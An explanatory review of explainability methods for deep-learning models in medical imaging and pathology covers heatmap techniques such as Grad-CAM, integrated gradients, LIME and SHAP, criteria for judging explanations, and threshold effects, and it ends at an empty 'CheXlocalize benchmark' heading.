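# Explaining deep-learning models in medical imaging and digital pathology: techniques, validation and limits

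## What does it mean to explain a network that reads scans or slides?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods for finding out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. In medical imaging the models are mostly deep neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the program's outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. Radiologists use such networks to help read mammograms, find lung nodules and flag bleeding inside the skull, and regulators have approved products that look for cancer in digitised tissue slides. The network takes in an image and outputs a number or a label. It is commonly called a "black box" because nobody wrote down the rule that connects the two, and reading through the adjustable numbers does not reveal it.

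The most familiar way to explain these models is the heatmap, or saliency map, an overlay that colours each area of the image by how much it supposedly mattered to the output. Other explanations name medical concepts, show similar past cases, alter the image until the output changes, or give reasons in words. All of them describe a calculation, so it helps to know roughly what that calculation is.

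### From pixels to a score

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional neural network, for years the dominant design in this field, slides small filters across that grid. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains the process for radiologists. Each filter, or kernel, is a grid of numbers, typically three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the nine kernel values by the nine pixel values underneath and adds up the products. Suppose every row of the kernel is −1, 0, 1. Over an evenly grey patch, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch with brightness 50 down its left column and 200 down its right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 50) = 450. This kernel therefore responds to vertical edges, and the grid of its responses across the whole image is called a feature map.

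Each layer has many kernels, so it produces many feature maps. The network sets negative values to zero and shrinks the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block (pooling). The next layer's kernels then respond to combinations of these features. After dozens of layers, one value in a feature map can depend on a large area of the lung. The late maps are coarse but keep the rough layout of the image, which many heatmap methods use.

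The last step turns feature maps into a class score, one number for each possible answer. In a common arrangement the network averages each final feature map $k$ to a single value $\bar f_k$, multiplies it by a weight $w_{c,k}$ that belongs to class $c$ (say, pneumonia), and adds everything up with a constant:

$$s_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar f_k + b_c$$

For a yes-or-no question, a sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, then converts the class score $s$ to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88.

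Training sets the kernels and weights. It compares the network's output with the correct label, computes how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly (the gradient), and adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the error. Gradients are also useful for explanation, because the same calculation can measure how much a class score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

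*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example, a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays. The detector shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through a 121-layer network to get a single probability of pneumonia, and produces a heatmap to lay over the image. The dataset contained 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted the diagnoses used as labels from radiologists' written reports, so strictly speaking the network learned to predict what that software would find in a report.

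The vision transformer described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. With patches 16 pixels on a side, an image of CheXNet's size would give 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The model converts each patch into a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version) and adds numbers that encode the patch's position. Self-attention then updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. An extra list called the class token, which belongs to no patch, also takes part in this mixing. After twelve or more layers, the model computes the class scores from the final state of the class token alone.

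A convolutional network first combines neighbouring pixels, then draws on gradually larger areas of the image. In a transformer, opposite corners of the image can influence each other from the first layer, and the model has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. So an explanation method that relies on the internals of one design may not work for the other, as Innani, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*.

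### From a score to a yes or no

Software reports a finding as "present" only when its probability reaches a decision threshold, which somebody has to set. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that choice affects the results. The study ran one vendor's system on outpatient X-rays from a Munich university hospital, looking for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus instead of air) that suggested pneumonia. At the vendor's threshold of 0.185, the system caught 53.2% of the consolidations that a radiologist had identified in a sample of 200 X-rays (its sensitivity) and correctly left 86.9% of the X-rays without consolidation unflagged (its specificity). At a threshold of 0.044, sensitivity rose to 97.9% and specificity fell to 29.4%, while the share of all outpatient X-rays flagged rose from 18.2% to 69.9%.

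The network is the same at these two thresholds, but an X-ray with a score of 0.10 is negative at one and positive at the other. An explanation of the score would be identical in both cases. Most explanation methods account for the score, whereas people choose the threshold by weighing missed cases against false alarms.

In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, a tool made for adults found 122 of 144 consolidations in children, but it also flagged consolidation in 119 of the 814 X-rays that had none. Almost half of its consolidation alarms were therefore false positives.

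Researchers who want to judge a model without choosing a threshold usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CheXNet reached 0.768 for pneumonia, so an X-ray labelled with pneumonia scored higher than one without that label about 77 times in 100.

None of these figures shows why a model scores as it does. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for practising radiologists, cites models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. Such a model can have an excellent AUROC and still miss the untreated patients who most need to be found. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign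 of the disease.

### What the models produce

Commercial radiology software tends to report a fixed list of findings. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested one such product on 940 patients. For each chest X-ray, the product gives seven yes-or-no answers, including consolidation, nodule and fracture, each at a threshold of 0.50, and draws a box around whatever it flags. Its sensitivity for consolidation was 77% and its specificity was 82%. The box shows the radiologist the location of a suspected finding but does not show what in that area raised the score.

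Pathology models work from whole-slide images, which are digitised microscope slides that often contain billions of pixels. Software cuts the slide into small tiles and usually combines them into one answer for the whole slide, often by multiple-instance learning, which needs a label only for the slide. The answer may be a diagnosis, a tumour grade, an estimate of survival, or a biomarker such as a gene mutation that a laboratory would otherwise test for. Some pathology models produce outputs a pathologist can check directly, such as an outline of every gland or a count of dividing cells. A mutation predicted from tissue texture is much harder to check by eye, so the demand for an explanation is stronger.

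In radiation therapy, networks also produce contours, dose predictions and outcome estimates. A contour outlines a tumour, or an organ the beam should spare, on each slice of a scan, and the network draws it by computing a class score for every pixel. A dose prediction assigns an amount of radiation to every small volume of tissue, so its output is continuous, with no threshold. An outcome model estimates, for example, the chance that the tumour will return or that treatment will injure healthy tissue. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) note in *Evaluating Explainability* that what a heatmap has to show depends on the task. For a classifier, it highlights regions that contributed to one answer. For a contour, it has to account for decisions about individual pixels, and for a continuous output, it has to show how regions raise or lower the predicted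 value.

### Kinds of explanation, and who wants them

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model, so it can misrepresent how the model works even when the model's prediction is correct. Most heatmaps are post hoc. An intrinsic explanation is part of the model's own computation. Innani and colleagues give the example of a simple formula that predicts tumour grade from the size of cell nuclei, the number of dividing cells and the density of glands. A pathologist can read each feature's contribution directly from the formula.

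The line between intrinsic and post hoc explanations is not always clear. Many slide models compute attention weights, the learned share each tile receives when the model averages tile features into one representation of the slide. These weights seem intrinsic because the model produces them with its prediction, without extra computation. But Innani and colleagues warn that a tile can have a high weight without having mattered to the prediction, and they want attention maps to pass the same tests as post hoc explanations.

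Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one case, for instance that a patient's risk score is high because of a cluster of dividing cells in one part of the slide. A global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as which tissue features most influence its predictions across a thousand patients. A sensible heatmap for one X-ray is weak evidence about how the model handles another.

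People want different things from an explanation depending on what they can do with it. Developers want to find causes they can act on. If a model treats one group of patients differently because the training data were unbalanced, they can collect more data. A clinician with a patient waiting mostly wants to know whether to rely on the output for that patient. Durak and colleagues add that clinicians also evaluate products before a hospital adopts them and report odd behaviour to the developer, and explaining a single case is not enough for those tasks.

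Regulators need evidence they can compare across products, and much of what they ask for is transparency: documentation of the training data, the intended use and the known failures. Transparency is different from explaining a case. Innani and colleagues observe that a vendor can supply a heatmap for every slide without disclosing who was in the training data, and that a model can remain unreadable even when a laboratory publishes every detail of it. Patients get the least attention in these papers. Innani and colleagues include them under "contestability", the ability to challenge an output, for example by asking for a human to review an AI-assisted diagnosis again.

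### Four criteria for a good explanation

Researchers have produced explanations much more often than they have tested them. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, but only one used a formal measure of the explanation's quality.

Lago and colleagues proposed four criteria to fill the gap. The journal version of their paper, *Evaluating Explainability*, appeared in January 2026. They tried the first three criteria on heatmaps for synthetic mammograms and drew up a scorecard for reporting results.

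Consistency is how little an explanation changes when the image changes in ways that should not matter, such as a slight rotation or added noise. One way to measure it is to divide the area highlighted both before and after the change by the total area highlighted in either case, a ratio called intersection over union.

Plausibility is agreement with what a human expert would mark. For pneumonia, a plausible heatmap highlights the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of it. The same overlap measure can be used to compare the heatmap with the radiologist's outline. This test uses only the explanation and the outline, not the model itself.

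An explanation has fidelity, also called faithfulness, if it matches what the model computed. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing the highlighted region and checking whether the model's score changes. Fidelity is distinct from accuracy, since a faithful explanation of a bad model will show the model's bad reasons.

An explanation is useful if people do their task better or faster with it than without it. Only a study with medical professionals can establish this, so usefulness is the most expensive criterion to test.

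A chest X-ray might show pneumonia in the lower right lung and a hospital's text marker in one corner. A network might correctly give it a 0.90 probability of pneumonia, while a heatmap highlights the marker. No radiologist would accept this explanation, so its plausibility is close to nil. But if covering the marker lowers the probability to 0.20, while covering the diseased lung lowers it only to 0.88, the heatmap has high fidelity because the network relied on the marker. A different method, applied to the same network and X-ray, might highlight the lower right lung instead. That heatmap would look plausible but misrepresent how the network reached its prediction. Durak and colleagues consider the plausible but unfaithful heatmap more worrying, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking.

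Published examples are harder to interpret. *Self-supervised deep convolutional neural network for chest X-ray classification* (2021) presents six correctly classified pneumonia X-rays whose heatmaps cover the visible disease and also areas outside the lungs. The paper attributes the stray areas to a probable mistake by either the heatmap method or the network, but there is no way to tell which without a fidelity test. In *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Networks models for pediatric pneumonia diagnosis* (2020), the consolidation heatmap for one child's X-ray marks a real sign of disease in the upper left lung, yet the network put the probability of consolidation at just 26.3%. A doctor who saw only the heatmap would think the network had found the pneumonia, but the network missed it at a threshold of 50%.

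The FDA scientists want evaluators to apply the criteria in a fixed order (consistency, plausibility, fidelity, usefulness), so that weak methods are eliminated before anyone pays for a study with doctors. This order suits their purpose, choosing what to show a clinician, but it suits a developer less well. A heatmap that highlights a text marker would fail on plausibility before anyone checked its fidelity, yet a developer looking for shortcuts needs to see it. *Evaluating Explainability* uses a similar case, a classifier that responds to patient information in the image background, to argue for measuring plausibility and fidelity independently. The framework sets no pass marks, so each application has to justify its own.

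Pathologists use partly different terms for the same ideas. Innani and colleagues use "causal validity" for whether a highlighted feature influences the model's prediction, and "causability" for whether the explanation helps a pathologist form a clinically meaningful understanding of the output. If a survival model for brain tumours depends on a region of dying tissue with a pattern known to signal a poor outlook, an explanation that highlights the region has both. An explanation showing that the model depends on the edge of the slide has causal validity but no causability.

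Causal validity is very close to fidelity. Innani and colleagues call the two distinct but describe the same test for both, which is to remove the highlighted region and see whether the prediction degrades. Causability overlaps with both plausibility and usefulness, because it depends on where the colours fall and on what the expert gains. Despite their names, neither causal validity nor causability concerns what causes the disease. Innani and colleagues use "interpretability" for a property of models that people can understand without added explanation, whereas the FDA scientists use it for a part of usefulness, namely how easily a clinician can take in the explanation provided.

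## How is a heatmap computed?

A heatmap starts as a grid of attributions, which are numbers that an explanation method assigns to pixels or regions to represent their contributions to the prediction. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, sort the methods into two groups. Perturbation methods change parts of the image, run the network again and record how the output changes. Backpropagation methods run the network once or a few times and trace the output back towards the pixels, usually with gradients. Backpropagation is much faster, but its attributions are less directly tied to how the output changes when the image is altered.

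### The class activation map

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the class activation map for networks that end in average pooling and a linear layer. The map shows how much each position in the final feature maps contributed to the class score.

Let $f_k(i,j)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, on a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. For a single class with weights $w_k$ and bias $b$, the class score with the averaging written out is

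$$z = \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j) \right) + b$$

The class activation map uses the same weights but leaves out the averaging:

$$M(i,j) = \sum_k w_k\, f_k(i,j)$$

Adding up the map over all positions and swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$\sum_{i,j} M(i,j) = \sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j) = HW\,(z - b)$$

Take two 2 × 2 feature maps with weights 1 and −0.5, and a bias of 0.2:

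$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both average to 1, so the score is 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The class activation map is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its entries sum to 2, which equals 4 × (0.7 − 0.2).

In these networks, the heatmap contains the same numbers as the score before the network adds them up, so a high score guarantees that there is positive evidence somewhere on the map. A bright heatmap next to a high probability is therefore not a second piece of evidence for the diagnosis, although a doctor might take it as one. The map adds only the location of the evidence in the score. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) calls it a "spatial rearrangement" of that evidence.

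The map takes almost no extra computation. One run of the network gives the maps for every class, and the user chooses only which class to display. However, the method works only with certain architectures. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of several networks with average pooling and retrain them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points. Many chest X-ray networks, including CheXNet, already have the required final layers.

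### Grad-CAM and what it discards

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, extends the idea to other convolutional networks without retraining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the class weights with gradients. For each feature map in a chosen layer, the method computes how much the score would change if each value in the map rose slightly, then averages these gradients over all positions:

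$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z}{\partial f_k(i,j)}, \qquad L(i,j) = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k f_k(i,j)\right)$$

The output $z$ can be any quantity with a gradient, such as the score for a word in a caption. Computing the heatmap takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

In a network with average pooling and a linear layer, every position in map $k$ has the same gradient, $w_k/(HW)$. Grad-CAM is then the class activation map divided by $HW$, with negative values set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed this on eight X-rays, where the two maps differed by at most 0.0000153 after rescaling and the peak value was 31.25.

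In the worked example, the averaged gradients are 0.25 and −0.125. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.25 & -0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

and it sums to 0.5, which is $z - b$. Afterwards only the 1 in the top left corner remains, and the evidence against the finding is gone. If the second feature map had held 8s instead of 2s, the score would have been 1 − 2 + 0.2 = −0.8, and the probability would have dropped from 0.67 to 0.31. Grad-CAM would have produced exactly the same heatmap.

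Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, this step reduced the error rate of boxes drawn from the maps from 74.98% to 59.65%. This reasoning works well for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but it is weaker for a yes-or-no question about pneumonia, where a negative region may be healthy lung that correctly lowered the score.

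### Why small lesions blur

Grad-CAM users also have to choose a layer, usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers located objects progressively worse, since those layers respond to local patterns like edges. But the last layer has a very coarse grid. In the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues used, an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels ends up as feature maps of 10 × 10, so each cell stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels. If the X-ray covers 40 centimetres of the patient, the smallest area the map can show is 4 centimetres wide, which is larger than a nodule, a term radiologists reserve for spots of up to 3 centimetres.

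Software enlarges the 10 × 10 grid to the size of the X-ray by interpolating between cells. This produces smooth blobs that seem more precise than they are. Each cell also depends on an area of the image larger than its own block, so even the centre of a blob marks only a rough location.

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, GoogLeNet, whose final grid is 7 × 7, put its boxes in the wrong place for 60.1% of photographs. A modified version with a 14 × 14 grid did so for 56.4%, although it classified the photographs slightly less well. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM failed to highlight thin bicycles because even a 14 × 14 grid was too coarse. They proposed multiplying the enlarged map by a fine-grained gradient map, which gives sharper pictures.

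### Gradients at the pixels

The finest maps come from following the gradient all the way back to the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the fact that a network behaves almost like a linear formula for very small changes to an image $x$:

$$z(x + \delta) \approx z(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

The attribution of pixel $i$ is the absolute value of the score's gradient with respect to that pixel. For colour images, it is the largest absolute value across the colour channels. A single backward pass computes the whole map, and the method doesn't require choosing a layer or reference image. The map shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly, not how much each pixel contributed to the score.

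These maps are usually speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that no human could tell apart, so its value at any one image is partly accidental. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\big(x + \varepsilon_s\big), \qquad \varepsilon_s \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

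The user chooses the noise level and the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range and saw little change beyond 50 copies, so the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. They made these choices by eye because they had no ground truth to compare the maps with. They also left open the possibility that the speckle accurately reflects how the network works, in which case smoothing would remove something real. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid brightness range, and these impossible images add noise of their own to the map. In an X-ray with a black border, for example, about half of the noisy copies of each border pixel would be darker than black.

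The conversion to colours also affects how the heatmap looks. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues warn that unless the software caps these values, for instance at the 99th percentile, the rest of the map may be almost entirely black. Taking absolute values removes the distinction between pixels that raise the score and pixels that lower it. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which sharpens the picture but can copy edges from the image into a map that had none. The multiplication also gives every zero-valued pixel an attribution of zero.

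### Integrated gradients

A gradient can also be zero at a pixel that strongly influenced the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though $x$ caused the entire rise. The output of a network that is already certain of a diagnosis can be flat in the same way.

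Their method, integrated gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, often a black one. It computes gradients at many points along a straight line from the baseline to the image, then averages them:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

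With the exact integral, the attributions always add up to $z(x) - z(x')$, a property called completeness. The computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so users can check the result by comparing the sum of the attributions with this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value. Each step needs one gradient calculation.

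Completeness determines the total attribution but not how the method divides it among the pixels. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved paths from the baseline to the image also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal shares. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they propose other sets of axioms to justify the method.

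Choosing the baseline needs the most care in medicine. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an image that contains no signal and gets a score near zero. A black image does this for photographs, but on an X-ray black can be a signal. Air appears dark, so a pneumothorax shows as a dark area at the edge of the lung. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is close to zero for the darkest pixels, so they receive almost no attribution however strongly the network relied on them.

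Sundararajan and colleagues also tried the method, with a black image as the baseline, on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The attributions clustered on a few visible lesions and were positive around the rim and negative inside. They concluded that the network had focused on the lesions' boundaries.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and hands it back, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. In the common ε-rule, each unit $k$ divides its share $R_k$ among the units $j$ that fed it, in proportion to what they sent:

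$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k} + \varepsilon}\, R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, with the same sign as the sum it is added to, that prevents division by zero. If a unit with a share of 6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second.

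Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the user has to choose among several propagation rules. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP's attributions depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. They constructed two small networks that give identical outputs for every input, and LRP assigned them different attributions. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the explanation is for. The network's structure is irrelevant to a user who wants to know how the output responds to the image, but it might matter to a developer studying the internal calculation.

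### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top prediction became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. The attribution of a region $r$ is the drop in the output when $r$ is covered, $z(x) - z(x \text{ with } r \text{ covered})$.

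The user chooses the size, colour and step of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and thought 35 the best compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A smaller step requires more runs of the network. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 320-pixel X-ray in steps of 8 pixels takes 37 × 37 = 1,369 runs, and Singh and colleagues report that covering one pixel at a time can take several hours per image. The colour matters because a grey square over dark lung on an X-ray might resemble consolidation, so the score could rise when the square covers healthy tissue.

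Covering one region at a time also underestimates evidence that appears in more than one place. Suppose a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, and a network's score is 1.0 with both lungs visible, 0.8 with only one visible and 0 with neither. Covering one lung lowers the score by 0.2, so occlusion assigns 0.2 to each lung, although together they account for the full 1.0.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) covers several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and generate many copies with random sets of superpixels greyed out. They run the network on every copy and fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. Let $m_r$ be 1 if superpixel $r$ is visible and 0 if not, and let $x_m$ be the corresponding image.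 LIME chooses the numbers $\phi_r$ that minimise

$$\sum_m \pi(m)\,\Big[z(x_m) - \phi_0 - \sum_r \phi_r m_r\Big]^2, \qquad \pi(m) = e^{-D(x,\,x_m)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The weight $\pi$ makes copies close to the original image count for more. The fitted $\phi_r$ are the attributions. The formula keeps only a limited number of them, which was ten for the photographs that Ribeiro and colleagues explained.

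LIME requires more choices than any method described so far: how to cut the superpixels, what to cover them with, how fast the weight should fall with distance, how many copies to make and how many superpixels to keep. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, and criticises the greyed-out copies as unrealistic. *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020) used black to cover superpixels in tissue images, although empty glass on a microscope slide is never black. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction from a large image network.

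Dividing an image into superpixels is a particular problem in medical imaging. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls this step "crucial" to the explanation, because LIME can only highlight whole superpixels. The usual algorithms follow sharp edges, and many lesions have none. *LIMEcraft* (2021) found that noise changes the superpixels, and with them the areas that LIME marks, and offers a tool for drawing regions by hand. Some predictions depend on a property of the whole image, which no set of regions can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A medical equivalent would be a network that responds to the overall exposure of an X-ray.

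### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Their method, SHAP, treats regions of the image as players. For every possible set $S$ of the other regions, it computes how much the score changes when region $r$ joins, and it takes a weighted average:

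$$\phi_r = \sum_{S \not\ni r} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{r\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$M$ is the number of regions, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the regions in $S$ are known. In the two-lung example, a lung raises the score by 0.8 if it is added first and by 0.2 if it is added second. Each lung's attribution is the average, 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the full 1.0.

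LIME with equal weights on the four possible images also gives each lung 0.5. But its fitted formula includes a constant of 0.15, so it predicts 1.15 for the complete image instead of 1.0. Lundberg and Lee showed that a different choice of $\pi$ removes such errors and makes the linear fit return Shapley values. The method is called Kernel SHAP, and its weights are

$$\pi(m) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|m|}\,|m|\,(M-|m|)}$$

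where $|m|$ is the number of visible regions. The weight is infinite when all regions or none are visible, which forces the formula to be exactly right in both cases.

A region cannot be missing from an image, so SHAP fills it with content from a background set, usually a sample of other images, and averages the resulting scores. The attributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the background's average score, so they can change with the background even when the network and the X-ray stay the same. They explain why the patient's score is higher than a healthy person's if the background is healthy X-rays, or higher than the average patient's if it is all the hospital's patients. SHAP is usually approximated by assuming that regions are independent, which produces composite images with one patient's left lung and another's right.

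Calculating Shapley values exactly would require evaluating every combination of regions, more than a million billion for 50 superpixels, so Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of them. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the network, much as LRP does. Chapagai and colleagues used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a background set. They used 50 X-rays as background and 100 samples per explanation. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives the corresponding completeness property, that attributions with random baselines add up to the score minus the average baseline score. LIME and SHAP still took so much computation that Chapagai and colleagues ran them on at most 500 X-rays per hospital.

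SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree even when both are calculated exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two features. Both features are 0 at the baseline, and in the input the first is 1 and the second is 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because the score stays at 0 until both are present. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

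### Three-dimensional scans

CT and MRI scans are stacks of slices, and a network with three-dimensional kernels produces feature maps with a depth $D$ as well as a height and width. The formulas are the same except for an additional sum over depth. Grad-CAM averages its gradients over all three dimensions, and the values of the class activation map add up to $DHW(z-b)$.

Heatmaps of 3D scans are coarse too. If the network shrinks a scan by a factor of 32 in every direction, as DenseNet-121 does with X-rays, each cell of the map spans 32 slices. With slices 1 millimetre apart, a 6-millimetre lung nodule appears on about six slices, but its highlight extends over 30 or more. A radiologist scrolling through the scan would see the highlight on many slices before and after the nodule.

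Gradient methods need the same number of runs for a three-dimensional scan as for a flat image, though each run takes more time and memory. Occlusion slows down the most, because moving a 32-pixel cube through a 320 × 320 × 320 scan in steps of 8 takes 37³ = 50,653 runs, against 1,369 for the flat image. LIME and SHAP can avoid this growth by using a fixed number of larger three-dimensional regions, but the explanation is coarser. Some systems instead run a two-dimensional network on each slice and then combine the results. A heatmap for one slice explains that slice's features but doesn't show how much the slice contributed to the final answer.

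### Why transformers are a poor fit

A vision transformer computes the class score from the class token, which belongs to no patch, rather than from an average of final feature maps, so the identity behind the class activation map does not apply. Grad-CAM is usually applied at the last layer, but there the patches' final vectors have no effect on the score, so their gradients are all zero and the map is blank.

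Chapagai and colleagues therefore applied Grad-CAM one step earlier, to the patch lists entering the last attention layer. They treated the 20 × 20 patches of an X-ray as positions and the 768 numbers in each patch's list as feature maps. The calculation works, but combining the gradients over all patches loses information, because a patch's gradient depends on how much the class token draws from it, whereas every position has the same gradient in a convolutional network with average pooling. A patch with the right features can look bright even if the class token drew almost nothing from it. Earlier layers have also mixed information from the whole image into every patch, so a bright patch need not mark where the evidence came from.

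The transformer's Grad-CAM heatmaps were nearly uniform. Chapagai and colleagues divided the share of the heatmap that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so a heatmap spread evenly over the X-ray scores 1. Across three hospital datasets, for findings that the models reported as present, the typical score was 1.55 to 1.67 for the convolutional network and 0.98 to 1.21 for the transformer. The transformer's Grad-CAM values also correlated only weakly with those from LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP correlated moderately with each other (0.51 to 0.62).

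LRP needs new rules for transformers, because attention multiplies computed values by each other and the standard rules cover only multiplication by fixed weights. Attention weights alone may miss some of an input's influence. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that in earlier networks with attention, inputs also influence the output by other routes. Plain gradients and integrated gradients work on any network that has gradients, while occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the network's inputs and outputs. Chapagai and colleagues used LIME and SHAP as their reference methods for the transformer.

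## Do heatmaps mark the abnormality a radiologist would mark?

Researchers usually measure the plausibility of a heatmap by its overlap (intersection over union) with a radiologist's outline. If $A$ is the highlighted area and $B$ is the area inside the outline,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the heatmap highlights 40 pixels, the radiologist's outline contains 50, and 20 pixels are in both. Then 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 pixels are in at least one of the two areas, and the overlap score is 20/70, or 0.29. A perfect match would score 1.

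The hit rate is the share of images in which the heatmap's highest value falls inside the outline, which counts as a hit. It ignores the extent of the heatmap. In the example, the peak could be one of the 20 highlighted pixels inside the outline or one of the 20 outside it, so an overlap of 0.29 can go with a hit or a miss.

An overlap of 0.29 also doesn't show whether the heatmap was too large or just in the wrong place. *BrainFusionNet*, a 2026 paper on brain tumours in MRI, adds two measures that help distinguish these errors: the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the tumour (20/40 = 0.5 in the example) and the share of the tumour that the heatmap covers (20/50 = 0.4). A huge heatmap would score low on the first and high on the second.

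### The CheXlocalize benchmark

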